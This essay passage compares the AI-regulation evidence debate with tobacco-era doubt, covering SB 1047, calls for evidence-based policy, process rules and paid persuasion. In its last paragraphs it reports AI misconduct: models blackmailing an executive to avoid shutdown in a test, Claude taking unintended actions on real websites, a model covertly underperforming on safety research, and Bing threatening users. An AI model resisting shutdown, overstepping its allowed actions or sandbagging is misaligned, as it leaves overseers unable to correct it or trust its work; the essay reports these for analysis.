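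The plan may still have damaged the debate, because people now suspect critics who had nothing to do with it. *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026) describes an earlier example of such suspicion. After danah boyd helped write a report on children's safety online, a television reporter spent weeks investigating whether boyd had falsified data for the technology industry, and concluded that boyd had not. Judging boyd only by industry ties would have led to the wrong answer, since boyd spent much of a career in technology companies, though never at Meta.

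### Do calls for evidence delay AI regulation?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" around this time. Many came from critics of the bill who doubted that AI models could ever cause a catastrophe.

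Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, published one of these calls. They said the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt measures that are hard to reverse. In recommendations published by Stanford RegLab, they warned that significant laws might do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risks.

Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can keep people from getting the evidence. Companies decide what to reveal about their own systems, and some effects on society are hard to measure in a laboratory. They compare recent statements about AI with the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They also quote S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as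 "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The similar wording proves little. The Surgeon General's committee had already reported by 1965, so the doctor was asking for evidence that existed, whereas nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes in 2024. Asking for missing evidence is reasonable, but people who ask for it should also support ways of collecting it.

Casper and colleagues propose a practical test based on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it and often require them to keep records or share information. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because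 those rules produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced AI systems, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

Bommasani's position turned out to be fairly close to this. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason for governments to speed up research. Newsom had also asked three academics for a report on how to regulate AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that policymakers should consider modelling, simulations and historical experience, not only harms that have already happened. Its recommendations are similar to those of Casper and colleagues: more transparency,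 outside evaluations, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

The tobacco comparison is unfair to this group, because the cigarette companies never campaigned for rules that would have forced them to reveal what they knew. Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence as a single camp. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what governments should do before the evidence arrives, and how strong it must be to justify a ban or another costly restriction.

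Their complaint about disclosure is stronger. They say the 2024 statement did not mention the business interests of five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. After publication, the group added a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. These ties do not make the argument wrong, but readers deciding how much to trust a political recommendation would have wanted to know about them.

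Process rules can also fail. The 1965 law on cigarette packs required a mild warning but temporarily blocked tougher rules. A similar rule for AI could be a first step toward stronger regulation or a substitute for it, depending partly on which other rules the law blocks.

### How far does the comparison fit AI?

Much of the doubt about AI's largest risks is not manufactured, because experts have not agreed that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of severe and irreversible harm. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes "striking divides" among AI researchers on core issues. A company could still manufacture doubt about a narrower claim that researchers can already test, such as the claim that its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

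Epidemiologists could count deaths from smoking, but people who warn of an AI catastrophe are mostly predicting something that has not happened. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth, so a good record can be misleading. This is a sensible argument for taking precautions, but it does not show how likely a disaster is.

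The companies' incentives are different too. A cigarette maker gained nothing by telling people its product was dangerous, whereas an AI company that warns about its models may make them seem powerful, or encourage regulations that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary on who is making people anxious about AI, accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of profiting from fear. The company announced that its latest AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, gave the price at which selected organisations could use it.

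The commentary also describes paid persuasion on both sides. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter regulation, budgeted up to $8 million for an advertising campaign in 2026 and recruited ordinary people to spread its message. Another group, Build American AI, offered social media creators $5,000 a video to argue that safety rules would make the United States lose the technology race. The political committee behind Build American AI says it has raised or been promised more than $140 million, some of it from technology executives and investors. These payments are a reason to distrust the videos, but they are weak evidence about whether the underlying claims are true, and nobody has shown that they created the public's worries.

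Quoting results selectively can exaggerate a danger as easily as hide it. In 2025 Anthropic tested how AI models would behave in a fictional company if an executive planned to shut them down. Two models, one of them Anthropic's, blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. Many people repeated that figure without explaining that the researchers had deliberately removed nearly all the other options. The rate was zero when the models faced no threat and no conflict with the company's goals, and Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in real use.

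AI companies have since reported problems outside fictional scenarios, while Reynolds never published anything comparable about Camel cigarettes. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to government agencies. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on some safety research without saying so. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as improving AI's abilities.

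These reports weaken a simple comparison with tobacco, but they do not show that the companies publish everything important. Reynolds also published some of its research while withholding data on carcinogens. Casper and colleagues report that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a full account of what had gone wrong. AI companies therefore most resemble tobacco companies in their control of the evidence.
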